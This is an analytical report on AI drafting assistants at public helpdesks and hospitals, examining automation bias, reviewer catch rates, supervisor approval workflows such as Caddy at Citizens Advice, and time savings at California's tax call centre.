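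Doctors may also be pickier when a real patient is waiting for the reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how readily people send a draft untouched. But the live pilots don't show how many errors get through, because doctors in the simulation edited many of the drafts whose errors they missed.

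### Whether people defer to machines more than to experts

Earlier experiments on public-sector decisions seem to contradict this. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands and found no automation bias in any of them. In the first, 605 people received a prediction about a teacher's performance together with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert.

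The studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Gosciak and colleagues compared people who had a wrong suggestion with people who had none, which measured the harm of bad advice from a machine. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc compared two sources of advice. Someone who follows bad advice as readily from a computer as from a colleague shows no automation bias in Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc's test, but can still send a wrong answer. Their participants also had the contradicting evidence in front of them, while a helpdesk agent often has to look for it.

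Their results count against the idea that staff trust a suggestion more because it comes from a computer. If an agent would accept the same wrong answer from an experienced colleague, reminding the agent that a machine wrote the draft may not help much.

In their second study, Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. They call this selective adherence. At a benefits helpdesk, an agent might similarly question a draft that refuses help to one claimant but approve the same draft for another.

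The third study found no selective adherence. It took place after the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Gosciak and colleagues also varied the age and gender of the imaginary clients, and neither significantly affected caseworkers' accuracy. They didn't vary ethnicity, so their result doesn't rule out the pattern found in the second Dutch study.

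### Counting the wrong answers that go out

A wrong answer can leave a helpdesk in two ways. Either the draft was wrong and nobody corrected or stopped it, or the draft was right and the agent gave a wrong answer anyway. A short formula adds them together:

wrong answers sent = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)h

Here p is the share of drafts that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer corrects or stops, and h is the share of correct drafts that still end in a wrong answer.

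The caseworker experiment supplies values for c and h. On the 35 questions in the table, caseworkers answered correctly beside 18.5% of the wrong suggestions, so c is 0.185. They answered wrongly beside 27.1% of the correct ones, so h is 0.271. Suppose that one suggestion in five is wrong, which is about the level that Gosciak and colleagues measured for Nava's own chatbot on their question sets (76% to 82% correct). Then p is 0.2, and the calculation is:

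0.2 × 0.815 + 0.8 × 0.271 = 0.163 + 0.217 = 0.38

Out of 100 answers, 38 would be wrong, 16 of them after a wrong suggestion and 22 after a correct one. Without a tool, 62 would be wrong. At these rates, failing to use correct suggestions causes more wrong answers than wrong suggestions do, as long as fewer than about a quarter of suggestions are wrong.

According to the formula, halving the share of wrong suggestions would reduce the 38 wrong answers to about 33. Doubling the catch rate would reduce them to 34, and halving h would reduce them to 27.

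All of this assumes that c and h stay the same as the tool's accuracy changes. The experiment gives some support for that. If both are constant, each extra point of tool accuracy should add 0.54 points to caseworkers' accuracy (72.9 minus 18.5, divided by 100), which is close to the 0.57 that the researchers estimated.

The value of c is less certain for a tool that is rarely wrong. Based on the group sizes, caseworkers saw 583 wrong suggestions, of which 432 went to the 26 people with the least accurate tools. Only 67 went to people whose tool was right at least 93% of the time. A helpdesk would hope to use a tool that accurate, but the experiment provides very little evidence about how often its staff would catch the tool's mistakes.

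The value of h probably doesn't carry over to email. A caseworker in the test had to choose an answer, and could choose wrongly even when shown good advice. An agent with a correct draft email only has to send it, and could make it wrong only by rewriting it. h could be higher on the phone, because the agent puts the draft into her own words.

This changes which error matters most. At GOV.UK Chat's accuracy, the Department for Education's tool would produce about 80 faulty drafts out of 800 a month. Staff would stop about 15 and send 65 at the caseworkers' catch rate, or stop about 27 and send 53 at the doctors' rate. If staff also spoiled 2% of the correct drafts, a figure assumed only for illustration, they would add about 14 wrong answers. Missed errors would then far outnumber correct drafts that staff spoiled, the reverse of what happened in the experiment.

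### How accurate a tool must be to help

Because wrong suggestions do harm and correct ones do good, there is a level of accuracy at which the two cancel out. Below it, staff would do better without the tool. Gosciak and colleagues don't calculate this level, but it follows from their figures by simple arithmetic. If a is the tool's accuracy, staff break even on easy questions when:

85.4a + 29.7(1 − a) = 75

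The left side is the score caseworkers would get with a mixture of correct and wrong suggestions, and the right side is their score without any. The solution is a = (75 − 29.7) ÷ (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%, so a tool that is right 80% of the time would slightly lower scores on easy questions. The same calculation gives 56% for medium questions and 17% for hard ones. Almost any tool would help on hard questions, because caseworkers were close to guessing without suggestions.

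The 81% figure is uncertain because it rests on only four questions, and the way the researchers labelled them probably inflates it. They labelled a question easy if the control group did well on it, but on average only about 16 people in that group answered each question. Some questions will have been labelled easy through luck, and their true unaided score would be lower than 75%. If it were 70%, the break-even point would fall to 72%. The reverse happens with hard questions, where unlucky guesses make the unaided score look too low and the tool look too helpful.

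The general finding that a tool has to be better to help staff who already know more is more reliable than the exact figure. The models in the experiment tended to make mistakes on the same questions as caseworkers. Of the 35 questions with a wrong suggestion, 20 were hard and only four were easy. A tool with an overall accuracy of 80% might therefore be right on 95% of routine questions and far fewer obscure ones, and so could help with both, but the overall score alone isn't enough to tell whether this is the case.

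Government helpdesk agents know their programmes better than these caseworkers did, so they will find more of their questions easy. But they may also catch more errors, which would lower the break-even point. Nobody has measured together how accurate agents are without the tool and how often they catch its errors, and a department needs both numbers to tell whether its tool is accurate enough for its staff.

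## Who approves an answer, and what makes the check more careful

The caseworkers and doctors who missed so many errors were each checking suggestions alone. With Caddy, the Incubator for AI's assistant for Citizens Advice offices, a supervisor checks the suggestions instead. Citizens Advice is a network of charities, and some of its advisers are volunteers, but its advisers answer questions about benefits, tax, housing and debt much as government helpdesk agents do.

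### From a chat message to an approved draft

Before Caddy, a trainee with a difficult case messaged a supervisor and waited for guidance, according to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*. As demand grew, supervisors could not keep up. UKAuthority's *i.AI and Citizens Advice develop AI assistant* reports that the Incubator and the Citizens Advice group for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford jointly developed a prototype. Stuart Pearson, the group's head of innovation, says in SCVO's *Building Caddy* that the prototype took about four weeks and a robust version about a year, with people working on it roughly two days a week.

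An adviser now types the question into the office's usual chat software. Caddy searches GOV.UK and the Citizens Advice knowledge base and drafts an answer with links. The supervisor approves or rejects the draft with a thumbs up or thumbs down and can add corrections or context. If the supervisor approves it, the adviser receives the answer with any additions and explains it to the client. If the supervisor rejects it, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to *Introducing Caddy*, so a rejected draft cannot mislead the adviser.

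The pilot ran for four to six weeks in six local offices. The Incubator's project page, *Caddy*, describes a randomised controlled trial in which 80% of drafts were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, and approved answers came back in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

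The public accounts don't give the number of advisers or questions, or explain whether the trial randomised people, offices or enquiries. Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), which the UK government published, tells evaluators to describe the comparison group clearly so that readers can interpret the results. Without that description, it is hard to interpret the finding that advisers with Caddy were twice as confident. The two groups may have differed only in whether they had Caddy, or the advisers with Caddy may also have had quicker access to a supervisor.

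The accounts also give different times. Sky News reported that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. Stanford Law School reports that response times fell from ten minutes to four, and calls this a 50% drop, although it is 60%. The Incubator itself mentions only the time taken to answer a question. An adviser who waits four minutes for an approved answer can hardly finish the whole call in that time, so Sky's figures probably describe the wait for an answer, unless most of the calls averaged did not involve Caddy.

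*Building better frontline services*, a later Incubator page, reports that Caddy has spread to over 40 offices, with more than 70 waiting, and UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* reports plans for pilots in government departments. The later Incubator page also states that Caddy sends answers for human checks "when needed", whereas the earlier one stated that people always reviewed them. This could be loose wording, or Citizens Advice may have begun to let some answers through without a supervisor's approval.

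### Why an approval rate doesn't measure accuracy

Supervisors approved 80% of Caddy's drafts, which Stanford Law School reports as Caddy giving correct answers eight times out of ten. Approval would measure accuracy only if supervisors stopped every wrong draft and approved every correct one. Randomisation doesn't solve this, because the figure covers only Caddy's drafts and has no comparison group.

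The table shows what an 80% approval rate could mean for 100 drafts if supervisors never reject a correct one.

| Share of wrong drafts that supervisors stop | Wrong drafts | Wrong answers among the 80 approved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 0 |
| Half | 40 | 20 |
| One third | 60 | 40 |

The doctors who checked messages to patients caught roughly one third of the errors. Caddy is unlikely to be wrong 60% of the time, given how similar tools have done in tests, but the approval rate alone cannot rule it out. Caddy could also have been right more than 80% of the time, if supervisors rejected some correct drafts because they were too long or left out useful context.

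Human reviewers can approve requests that should be rejected, as happened at a court in Los Angeles. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the court can give the company a default judgment without a hearing, after staff check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had law students recheck a random sample of 92 requests, each at least three times. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a debt too old to claim. Court staff had checked the requests without AI, spending about four minutes on each.

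The later Incubator page reports a 90% "approval rating from advisers", which measures how satisfied they are with Caddy. Advisers seldom find out what happened to the client afterwards, so a wrong answer that arrives quickly and reads well may still get a good rating. To estimate accuracy, Citizens Advice would need someone else to check a sample of approved answers against the guidance.

### What the adviser and the supervisor can each see

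Supervisors usually know the rules better than advisers, so they are more likely to notice when a draft omits an exception or relies on an old rule. But the adviser has spoken to the client. If the mother in the school admissions example had phoned, the adviser could have asked where the family was moving. A supervisor who doesn't know the new address will see a correct rule and approve the draft.

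Caddy's procedure gives both the supervisor and the adviser a chance to catch a mistake, because the adviser reads the approved answer before explaining it. If each independently caught a third of wrong drafts, 44% would get past both, compared with 67% past one. The real gain is probably smaller, because if a wrong draft is plausible enough for the supervisor to approve, the adviser may well believe it too. An adviser who knows the supervisor has approved an answer also has less reason to question it.

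Some advisers in the pilot did not want to wait for a supervisor in low-risk cases, and Citizens Advice is considering self-approval for experienced advisers. Someone at a charity event asked Pearson whether the money would be better spent on training than on supervisors who filter drafts. He called the supervisor a crucial safeguard, though he expects to automate answers that prove consistently correct. According to SCVO, Citizens Advice relies on supervisors' approval to meet the terms of its accreditation for immigration advice. Self-approval may therefore be unsuitable for immigration questions, even those that look simple.

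If approval depends on risk, someone has to judge the risk before anyone knows the answer. How easy a question sounds is a poor measure of its risk. Whether a cash gift counts as income is a routine question for a benefits helpdesk, but a wrong answer can leave a household in debt. It would be safer to sort questions by how much a mistake would harm the client, and to send anything about reportable income, legal deadlines or immigration status to a supervisor. Agents can approve replies about opening hours or the address for a form themselves.

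Citizens Advice also hopes to build a bank of "100% accurate" answers that supervisors have vetted and advisers can use without further review. This would save a lot of repeated checking. But it would also preserve any mistake a supervisor missed, and like the briefing packs, the bank would go out of date unless someone kept rechecking it.

Another option is to use the software's confidence to choose which answers a person reads. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran the checker 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. They also paid people on an online platform to rate the same sentences.

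The checker alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. When people decided the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident, and the checker decided the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%. The published percentages imply that most of the remaining errors were in the 1,638 sentences that no person checked. The checker got about 125 of those wrong, and people got about 80 of their 280 wrong.

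A helpdesk's tool could repeat the same error with high confidence. If last year's briefing pack is still in the knowledge base, the tool may give last year's deadline in all 50 runs. Low confidence is a good reason to send a draft to a supervisor, but a draft where a mistake would be serious needs that check even when confidence is high.

### The queue for a supervisor

If a helpdesk produces 200 drafts a day and a supervisor spends two minutes on each, the work takes 400 minutes, or about 6.7 hours. In theory, one supervisor can just fit this into a 7.5-hour working day.

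But enquiries don't arrive at even intervals. Several drafts may come in together, and a supervisor who is busy 89% of the time has little slack to clear them. If enquiries arrive at random and every check takes exactly two minutes, the standard formula for a queue gives the average wait before the supervisor opens a draft:

(0.89 × 2) ÷ (2 × (1 − 0.89)) ≈ 8 minutes

That would cancel out most of the time the tool saves. If agents approved half of the drafts themselves, the supervisor would have 3.3 hours of checking a day and the average wait would fall by about nine tenths, to under a minute. This helps explain why busy offices find self-approval attractive. A second supervisor would cut the wait further and keep every draft under review, but the office would have to pay another salary.

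Two minutes may also be too short. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* describes two pilots in which AI drafted over 500 letters confirming the debt advice clients had received. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed less than two to three minutes of editing. At those rates, 94 of the 200 drafts would need edits that could add up to 4.7 hours to the reading time, and about 16 would need more work than that. An email team can send some replies the next day, but a phone team can delay its answers only if its agents offer to call back.

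A supervisor with a growing queue can also save time by reading less carefully. Approvals then rise and waiting times fall, so a manager who watches only those two figures would think the service was improving.

### Asking reviewers for a reason

An organisation can instead try to make each check more careful. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether people accept fewer bad suggestions if they have to explain their decisions. Students on a data science course at an American university each wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 produced eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with false references or a data source unrelated to the topic.

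The main comparison involved 129 students. All of them decided on each suggestion separately, but 64 also had to write a brief reason every time they accepted or rejected one. The students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who didn't. They were no more likely to reject sound suggestions, accepting 86% of them compared with 81% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

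Extra clicks alone seem to achieve very little. Another group could accept all eight suggestions at once, and 32% did. Among students who had to click on each suggestion but didn't have to give a reason, 31% still accepted all eight. Adding an "I have checked this draft" box at a helpdesk is therefore unlikely to help much.

Written reasons have limits too. Ten of the 64 students still accepted everything, with comments such as "worth adding". Of those who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 objected only that it didn't suit their argument, so they would probably have accepted an invented theory that did. Tao and colleagues also could not separate the effect of giving a reason from the effect of spending longer on the decision.

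Excluding those who accepted everything, students took about five minutes to make the eight decisions with reasons and two minutes without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. On 200 drafts a day this would add about 73 minutes, which the supervisor in the example doesn't have. Requiring reasons would also be awkward on a live call, because the caller would have to wait while the agent typed. The requirement suits emails, or a supervisor who reviews only the riskier drafts. The students did the exercise only once, and some were repeating the same phrase by the eighth suggestion, so an agent with 50 drafts a day might soon paste in a stock reason. A narrower request, such as copying the sentence of guidance that supports the answer, would be harder to meet without looking, but the experiment didn't test this.

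### Showing the evidence

Jain and colleagues also tried different ways of helping people judge the 280 sentences on which their AI checker was least confident. Of ten groups of about 72 people each, one worked without help and the others saw different parts of the checker's output. The unaided group was right 69.3% of the time. Only one display significantly improved on this, raising accuracy to 73.3%. It showed web search results and short quotations from the pages, without the checker's reasoning or verdict.

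The gain was small, but it came without the usual drop in accuracy when the checker was wrong. People who saw only the checker's evidence did no worse than unaided people in those cases. When the checker was right, they were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided people. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

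A drafting tool cannot withhold its verdict altogether, because the suggested reply is the verdict. It could, however, show the relevant passages first and the draft only when the agent asks for it. dxw's trial at the Department for Education, in which specialists answered their colleagues' questions, came close to this. The assistant could not answer questions that depended on local circumstances, but it found the relevant parts of the national guidance, and the specialists then applied their local knowledge to them.

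Aids that help a beginner may hinder an experienced agent. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people after they had practised, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than working unaided.

Worledge and colleagues' tool decides whether a request for a default judgment meets each legal requirement and cites the passages it relied on. It extracts quotations, confirms that they appear in the case file, and then writes its explanation from them. The reviewer can click on a citation to see the highlighted page. A helpdesk tool could use the same method, since an agent who sees a link beside a sentence may wrongly assume that the source supports it.

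Sixty-six law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, half of the students with the tool and half without. Those with the tool were 26% faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across the requirements. The tool improved accuracy most where the work was mainly searching. For example, accuracy was 88% with the tool and 78% without it on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. Students corrected most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

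The other students had no AI at all, so the experiment shows the value of the whole tool but not the separate effect of the citations. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff average about four. The students knew the file contained everything they needed, but a helpdesk draft can be wrong because of something the caller hasn't mentioned.

The timings suggest that an agent could check one highlighted sentence while the caller holds, since students using the tool needed about 37 seconds per requirement. A draft with three separate claims would take nearly two minutes, about as long as the supervisor in the capacity example spends on a whole draft. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people took around four minutes per sentence, which is far too long for a call. So on the phone it makes sense to highlight the one passage the answer depends on and leave fuller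 checking to email or a call back.

### Learning when the tool has been wrong

None of these methods tells staff whether they judged correctly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied whether people learn to distrust a bad assistant. In the most informative of their experiments, 420 American undergraduates answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received AI advice on five of them. For the first four, the assistant was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student felt about 95% sure of. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question.

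Without feedback, students who discussed the questions with the assistant in a chat didn't learn to distrust it. On the fifth question, 48% gave in when the assistant had been wrong four times in a row, and 38% when it had been right every time. That difference could be due to chance. With feedback, only 21% gave in after the four wrong answers.

But feedback also made students more likely to follow a wrong answer from an assistant with a good record. Of those who had seen the assistant proved right four times, 67% then abandoned their own correct answer for its wrong one. A helpdesk tool that is right nine times out of ten will usually have a similar record. Telling agents how accurate it has been could make them less likely to catch a wrong draft, even if their trust is reasonable on average. It would be more useful to show them the particular mistakes the tool makes, such as quoting last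 year's deadlines, so they know what to check. Jones and colleagues didn't test that kind of feedback.

Feedback at a real helpdesk is also much slower. The students learned the answer within moments, while a benefits agent may never hear that a client now owes money. A helpdesk can't give such feedback during a call, because nobody yet knows whether the answer is right. It could show agents a few corrected answers the next day, but the experiment doesn't show whether delayed feedback works as well.

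The same experiment is relevant to another common proposal, that staff should write their own answer before they see the draft. Jain and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which requiring an initial decision reduced overreliance. The students in the experiment all gave an answer before they heard the advice, and many still abandoned it. No group saw the advice first, so answering first may have helped somewhat, but it didn't protect everyone. It would also take up most of the time that a draft is supposed to save. The chat itself seems to have made the assistant more persuasive. Across all conditions, 42% gave in after a conversation and 17% after a single line that stated the supposed answer. An agent who is unsure about a draft may therefore do better to check the guidance than to ask the tool to justify the draft.

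### What a reviewer needs

None of the participants in these four experiments worked on a government helpdesk or was dealing with a member of the public, so the effects may be larger or smaller in that setting. The conditions for a careful check are more likely to apply there, because they concern what any reviewer must be able to do.

A reviewer needs enough time to compare the draft with its source. Managers can time careful checks on a sample of drafts and set staffing to match. If they start instead from the number of supervisors they already have, the time for each check will depend on how many drafts are waiting.

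The reviewer also needs to see both the guidance and the original enquiry. A supervisor who sees only the adviser's one-line summary cannot tell whether the rule fits the client. Forwarding the original email solves this for written enquiries. For phone enquiries, the tool could prompt the adviser to enter the relevant facts, such as the client's age or new address, before it drafts a reply.

Staff **competence** is harder to ensure. dxw concluded that people who use such an assistant must be able to recognise inaccurate answers. Several of the students who noticed the invented theory did so because they already knew something about theories of learning, and Tao and colleagues warn that asking for reasons may mostly help people who are already well prepared. A new agent who doesn't know the rule still needs a supervisor, even when a written justification is required.

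Finally, a reviewer needs the **authority to reject** a draft and a practical way to do it. In Caddy, a thumbs down comes with comments that the adviser can use, so the client still gets help. An agent who approves her own drafts needs an equivalent, such as permission to ring a caller back without a penalty for the longer handling time. If rejecting a draft means missing a target while approving it takes one click, agents have a reason to approve drafts they doubt.

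## Effects on time, workload and control over the work

Checking a draft carefully takes time, which reduces the time a drafting tool saves. California's tax helpdesk found in an initial analysis that its AI assistant saved agents 1.5% of their time on calls. The UK Department for Education expects its tool to make drafting 30 times faster. Much of the difference arises because the first figure measures time on calls, while the second measures only drafting speed.

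### The California tax helpdesk

The California Department of Tax and Fee Administration (CDTFA) collects the state's sales taxes and many others. Government Technology's *In California, an AI Assistant Is Helping Collect Taxes* reports that about 120 staff answer roughly 800,000 questions a year. According to the trial contract for the AI assistant, CDTFA's *Agreement 2023-4207*, the time agents spend searching the guidance lengthens waits and raises the risk of a wrong answer.

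The 800,000 figure appears to date from 2022–23, when the State of California counted over 660,000 calls, 127,000 chat messages and 17,000 emails. In 2024–25, CDTFA staff answered 550,242 calls, 22,528 chats and 18,365 emails, or about 591,000 enquiries.

The department paid two suppliers one dollar each to test their tools in an isolated computing environment. Under the agreement with one of them, SymSoft Solutions, up to 50 staff would try the tool for 15 working days. The tool had to produce responses faster than agents did without AI and reach a "document result accuracy" of at least 95%. That phrase may mean only that the search finds the right document.

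Hollingsworth (2025) obtained a report on the trial for *Experts Urge Caution as State Tax Agencies Deploy Generative AI*. Response accuracy fell by 6% in the first phase and rose by 4% in the second, but without a starting level we can't tell whether the tool reached 95% accuracy. Almost all the agents who tried the tool thought it should be at least as accurate as a person.

In April 2025 California gave SymSoft a one-year contract worth up to $444,600 for an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Tax Department Keeps GenAI Use at Call Center* (2025). Agents began using the assistant with taxpayers on 22 August 2025.

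During a call, software transcribes the conversation and removes personal information. The assistant identifies the caller's question from the transcript, searches more than 16,000 pages of guidance, and suggests an answer that cites the statute or publication it is based on. The agent decides whether the answer is correct before passing it on. Agents don't have to use the assistant and can still ask a colleague or search by hand.

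### What a 1.5% saving is worth

On a ten-minute call, 1.5% is nine seconds. Thor Dunn, who runs the call centre, described this as a major improvement, and the department estimated that it could answer over 10,000 more calls a year. The gain would be closer to 8,400 calls at the 2024–25 volume. If the state spent the full value of the contract, each extra call would cost between $44 and $53.

That may still be worthwhile. A small saving per call can shorten a busy queue by much more than 1.5%, and a caller who hangs up may file late or pay the wrong tax. Under the formula used earlier for a supervisor's queue, if someone who is busy 95% of the time works 1.5% faster, the average wait falls by about a quarter. The figure would differ for a large team sharing one queue.

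The department also hopes to stop borrowing staff in the filing season, but 1.5% is far too little for that. CDTFA's *California Moving Forward with Generative Artificial Intelligence in State Call Center* (2025) reports that 280 people from elsewhere in the department help with calls at peak times. Call volume rises by over 50% in those periods, according to Government Technology. The call centre would have to shorten each call by a third to handle that increase with its usual staff working at their usual level.

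When Dunn gave the 1.5% figure, only about a quarter of the agents had started using the tool, and some of them had been using it for two weeks. Agents may become faster with practice, or the early users may have been those most likely to benefit.

Shorter waits alone wouldn't show that the assistant works, because waits had already fallen before the launch. In 2024–25, which ended before the launch, the average wait was two minutes and ten seconds, 21 seconds less than the year before. The department had switched to a new phone system in March 2024 and was answering fewer calls than two years earlier. To measure the assistant's effect, the department would need to compare similar agents with and without it over the same weeks.

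The state has said little about results since then. In August 2026 the California Governor's Office's *California's latest efficiency wins include access to life-saving heat tools* (2026) mentioned the customer service contract as an achievement but gave no results and no indication of whether the state had renewed it. All California departments can now buy Claude at half price, and since July 2026 they have had access to the state's own assistant, which can draft routine correspondence. California Department of Technology's *Poppy* mentions time savings in that assistant's pilot but gives no figures. The tax department may have extended the SymSoft contract, or it may have let it lapse and moved to one of these tools instead.

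### From thirty minutes to one

The Department for Education calls its Correspondence Drafter "30x quicker" than the existing process. That figure is based on its forecast, made before any user testing, that drafting will take one minute instead of 30.

Pasting in an email and waiting for a draft could plausibly take one minute, but staff must also review and edit the draft, check it again in a new email and add the recipient's address. The table shows how these steps affect the time saved on the 800 enquiries a month that the department hopes the tool will handle. Answering these by hand would take 400 hours.

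| Checking and editing per reply | Total time per reply | Gain over 30 minutes | Hours for 800 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 minute | 30 times | 13 |
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 times | 40 |
| 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 times | 80 |
| 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 2.7 times | 147 |
| 20 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.4 times | 280 |

Ten minutes is a reasonable allowance for checking a reply when the agent has to find the relevant rule in a briefing pack of up to 200 pages. Allowing that time would reduce the gain from thirtyfold to less than threefold, but the department would still save 253 of the 400 hours. Staffing or targets based on the one-minute figure would leave no time for checking.

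Some drafts will be unusable. If one in ten is, as GOV.UK Chat's accuracy would suggest, rewriting them by hand would take staff another 40 hours a month and reduce the gain to about twofold.

The 30-minute baseline may also be too high. It is an average for all correspondence, while the tool would handle the 80% of enquiries that the briefing packs cover. Those are probably easier than the rest, and staff may already answer many of them quickly with a standard paragraph.

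### How often staff use the help

A tool can save time only if staff use it. Caseworkers who used Nava's chatbot in the Los Angeles pilot averaged only about one prompt a week, and use declined over time. Chen and colleagues found promising signs that the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs less mentally taxing, but the results were inconclusive, the sample was small, and fewer people answered the final survey.

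Use also varied between workplaces. Organisations that quickly processed new clients used the chatbot more than those that worked with the same clients for a long time. The heaviest users were at sites where staff took an active part in training, managers kept encouraging use and colleagues helped each other. When the researchers asked caseworkers whether they would recommend the chatbot, 40% were enthusiastic. Subtracting the share of critics from the share of enthusiasts gave an overall score of 11, which implies that about 29% were critics.

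Caseworkers may still have to simplify the chatbot's answers before clients can use them. The answers averaged a reading level of 10th to 12th grade, roughly that of a 16- to 18-year-old, which is easier than the policy manuals but above the 8th-grade level recommended for the public.

Hospitals have measured in more detail how often staff use AI drafts, though only for written messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model raised the rate from 12% to 20%, which suggests that many of the early drafts didn't suit the staff.

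The New York system wrote a draft for every incoming message, although 80% of messages got no reply. If the 19.4% refers to messages that were answered, staff used only about four of every 100 drafts. The others cluttered the screen, and staff may have read some of them before deciding that no answer was necessary. The time from receiving a message to answering it still fell by 6.76%, although staff took slightly more steps to deal with each one. A helpdesk could avoid the unwanted drafts by producing one only when an agent asks for it.

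Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies by 100 doctors at a Dutch hospital over 16 weeks in 2024. The doctors could start from the AI draft or from a blank page. They chose the draft for 58% of replies, but only 227 of the 919 replies, about 25%, kept more than a tenth of its wording, so the difference from New York is smaller than it appears from the 58% figure.

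Departments in the Dutch hospital varied widely in how often they used the drafts. Neurologists started from the draft 95% of the time and oncologists 21%, although the AI had the same instructions for both. A government helpdesk might see a similar difference between, for example, passport renewals and disputed benefit claims, which an average for the whole organisation would hide.

### From writing to checking

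The Dutch hospital also recorded how long each stage took. The table compares replies that doctors wrote without a draft with those that started from one. The times are medians (half of the replies took longer), so the two stages don't add up exactly to the total.

| How the doctor replied | Reading before starting | Writing or editing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
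| Draft, mostly discarded | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| Draft, at least a tenth kept | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |

Doctors who kept some of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing but 19 seconds more reading. Their total time was four seconds shorter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who discarded most of the draft took longest, because they read it and then wrote the reply anyway. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the doctors chose when to use a draft and may have used drafts for different kinds of message.

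Replies that kept more of the draft were also longer (54 words compared with 34). Patients may have received fuller answers in the same time, or just wordier ones. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues didn't ask patients which replies they preferred. They suggest that starting from a draft may take less mental effort even when it takes as long, but they didn't measure this either.

Changing a draft often means rethinking it. At the hospital, one draft advised a patient who had had a stomach virus to wait three weeks before sending a stool sample. The doctor changed this to four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. Measured by the number of words changed, the edit was moderate, but the doctor had to work out the whole answer to make it.

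Researchers at Dartmouth College studied this editing work on a larger scale in 2026, using 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that AI drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or wrong details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. When a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux complained of constant nausea, the draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while her doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

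Tim Burdick, a doctor on the team, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks rewriting three quarters of a draft can take longer than starting afresh, and guesses that the benefit is substantial only when doctors change less than 30%. These thresholds are a clinician's judgement, because the researchers estimated the amount of editing by comparing AI drafts with doctors' real replies and have not yet measured how long it takes. Adapting the models to how individual doctors write reduced the estimated editing by 26%.

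Email teams in government can expect a similar shift from writing to checking, but any time saved will depend on how long replies took before. Doctors who already know the answer can type it in a minute or two, so a draft saves them little time. An agent who would have spent half an hour searching the manuals could save far more, provided that checking the draft doesn't require the same search.

### What helps and hinders on the phone

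AI can take over different tasks for phone agents. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent a week at the call centre of a power company in southern China and interviewed 13 of its staff. The assistant there transcribes calls and fills in forms. Three of the researchers worked for the company, which may have made staff less willing to criticise it. However, the staff routinely look up standard answers and record each enquiry, much as government helpdesk staff do.

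Staff liked having the transcript because they could scroll back for an address or an identity number instead of remembering it or asking the customer to repeat it. When one agent's headset failed and he could speak but not hear, he carried on by reading the customer's words on the screen.

But the transcript was unreliable with strong accents, Cantonese and phone numbers, which it split up so that agents had to enter them by hand. On long calls, it could stop after 10 or 15 minutes. These problems matter for a tool like California's, which uses a transcript to identify the caller's question. If the transcript gets the question wrong, the agent may get a well-sourced answer to a different question, so the agent has to check the answer against the conversation as well as the guidance.

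The automatic summaries also created work. Agents had to cut and rephrase them because they were wordy and the company required staff to record each enquiry in its standard terms. A team leader said of editing a template, "I might've done it faster by just typing it myself." Most staff ignored the software's attempts to detect customers' emotions. According to one agent, it judged emotion by volume and classed normal speech as a bad attitude.

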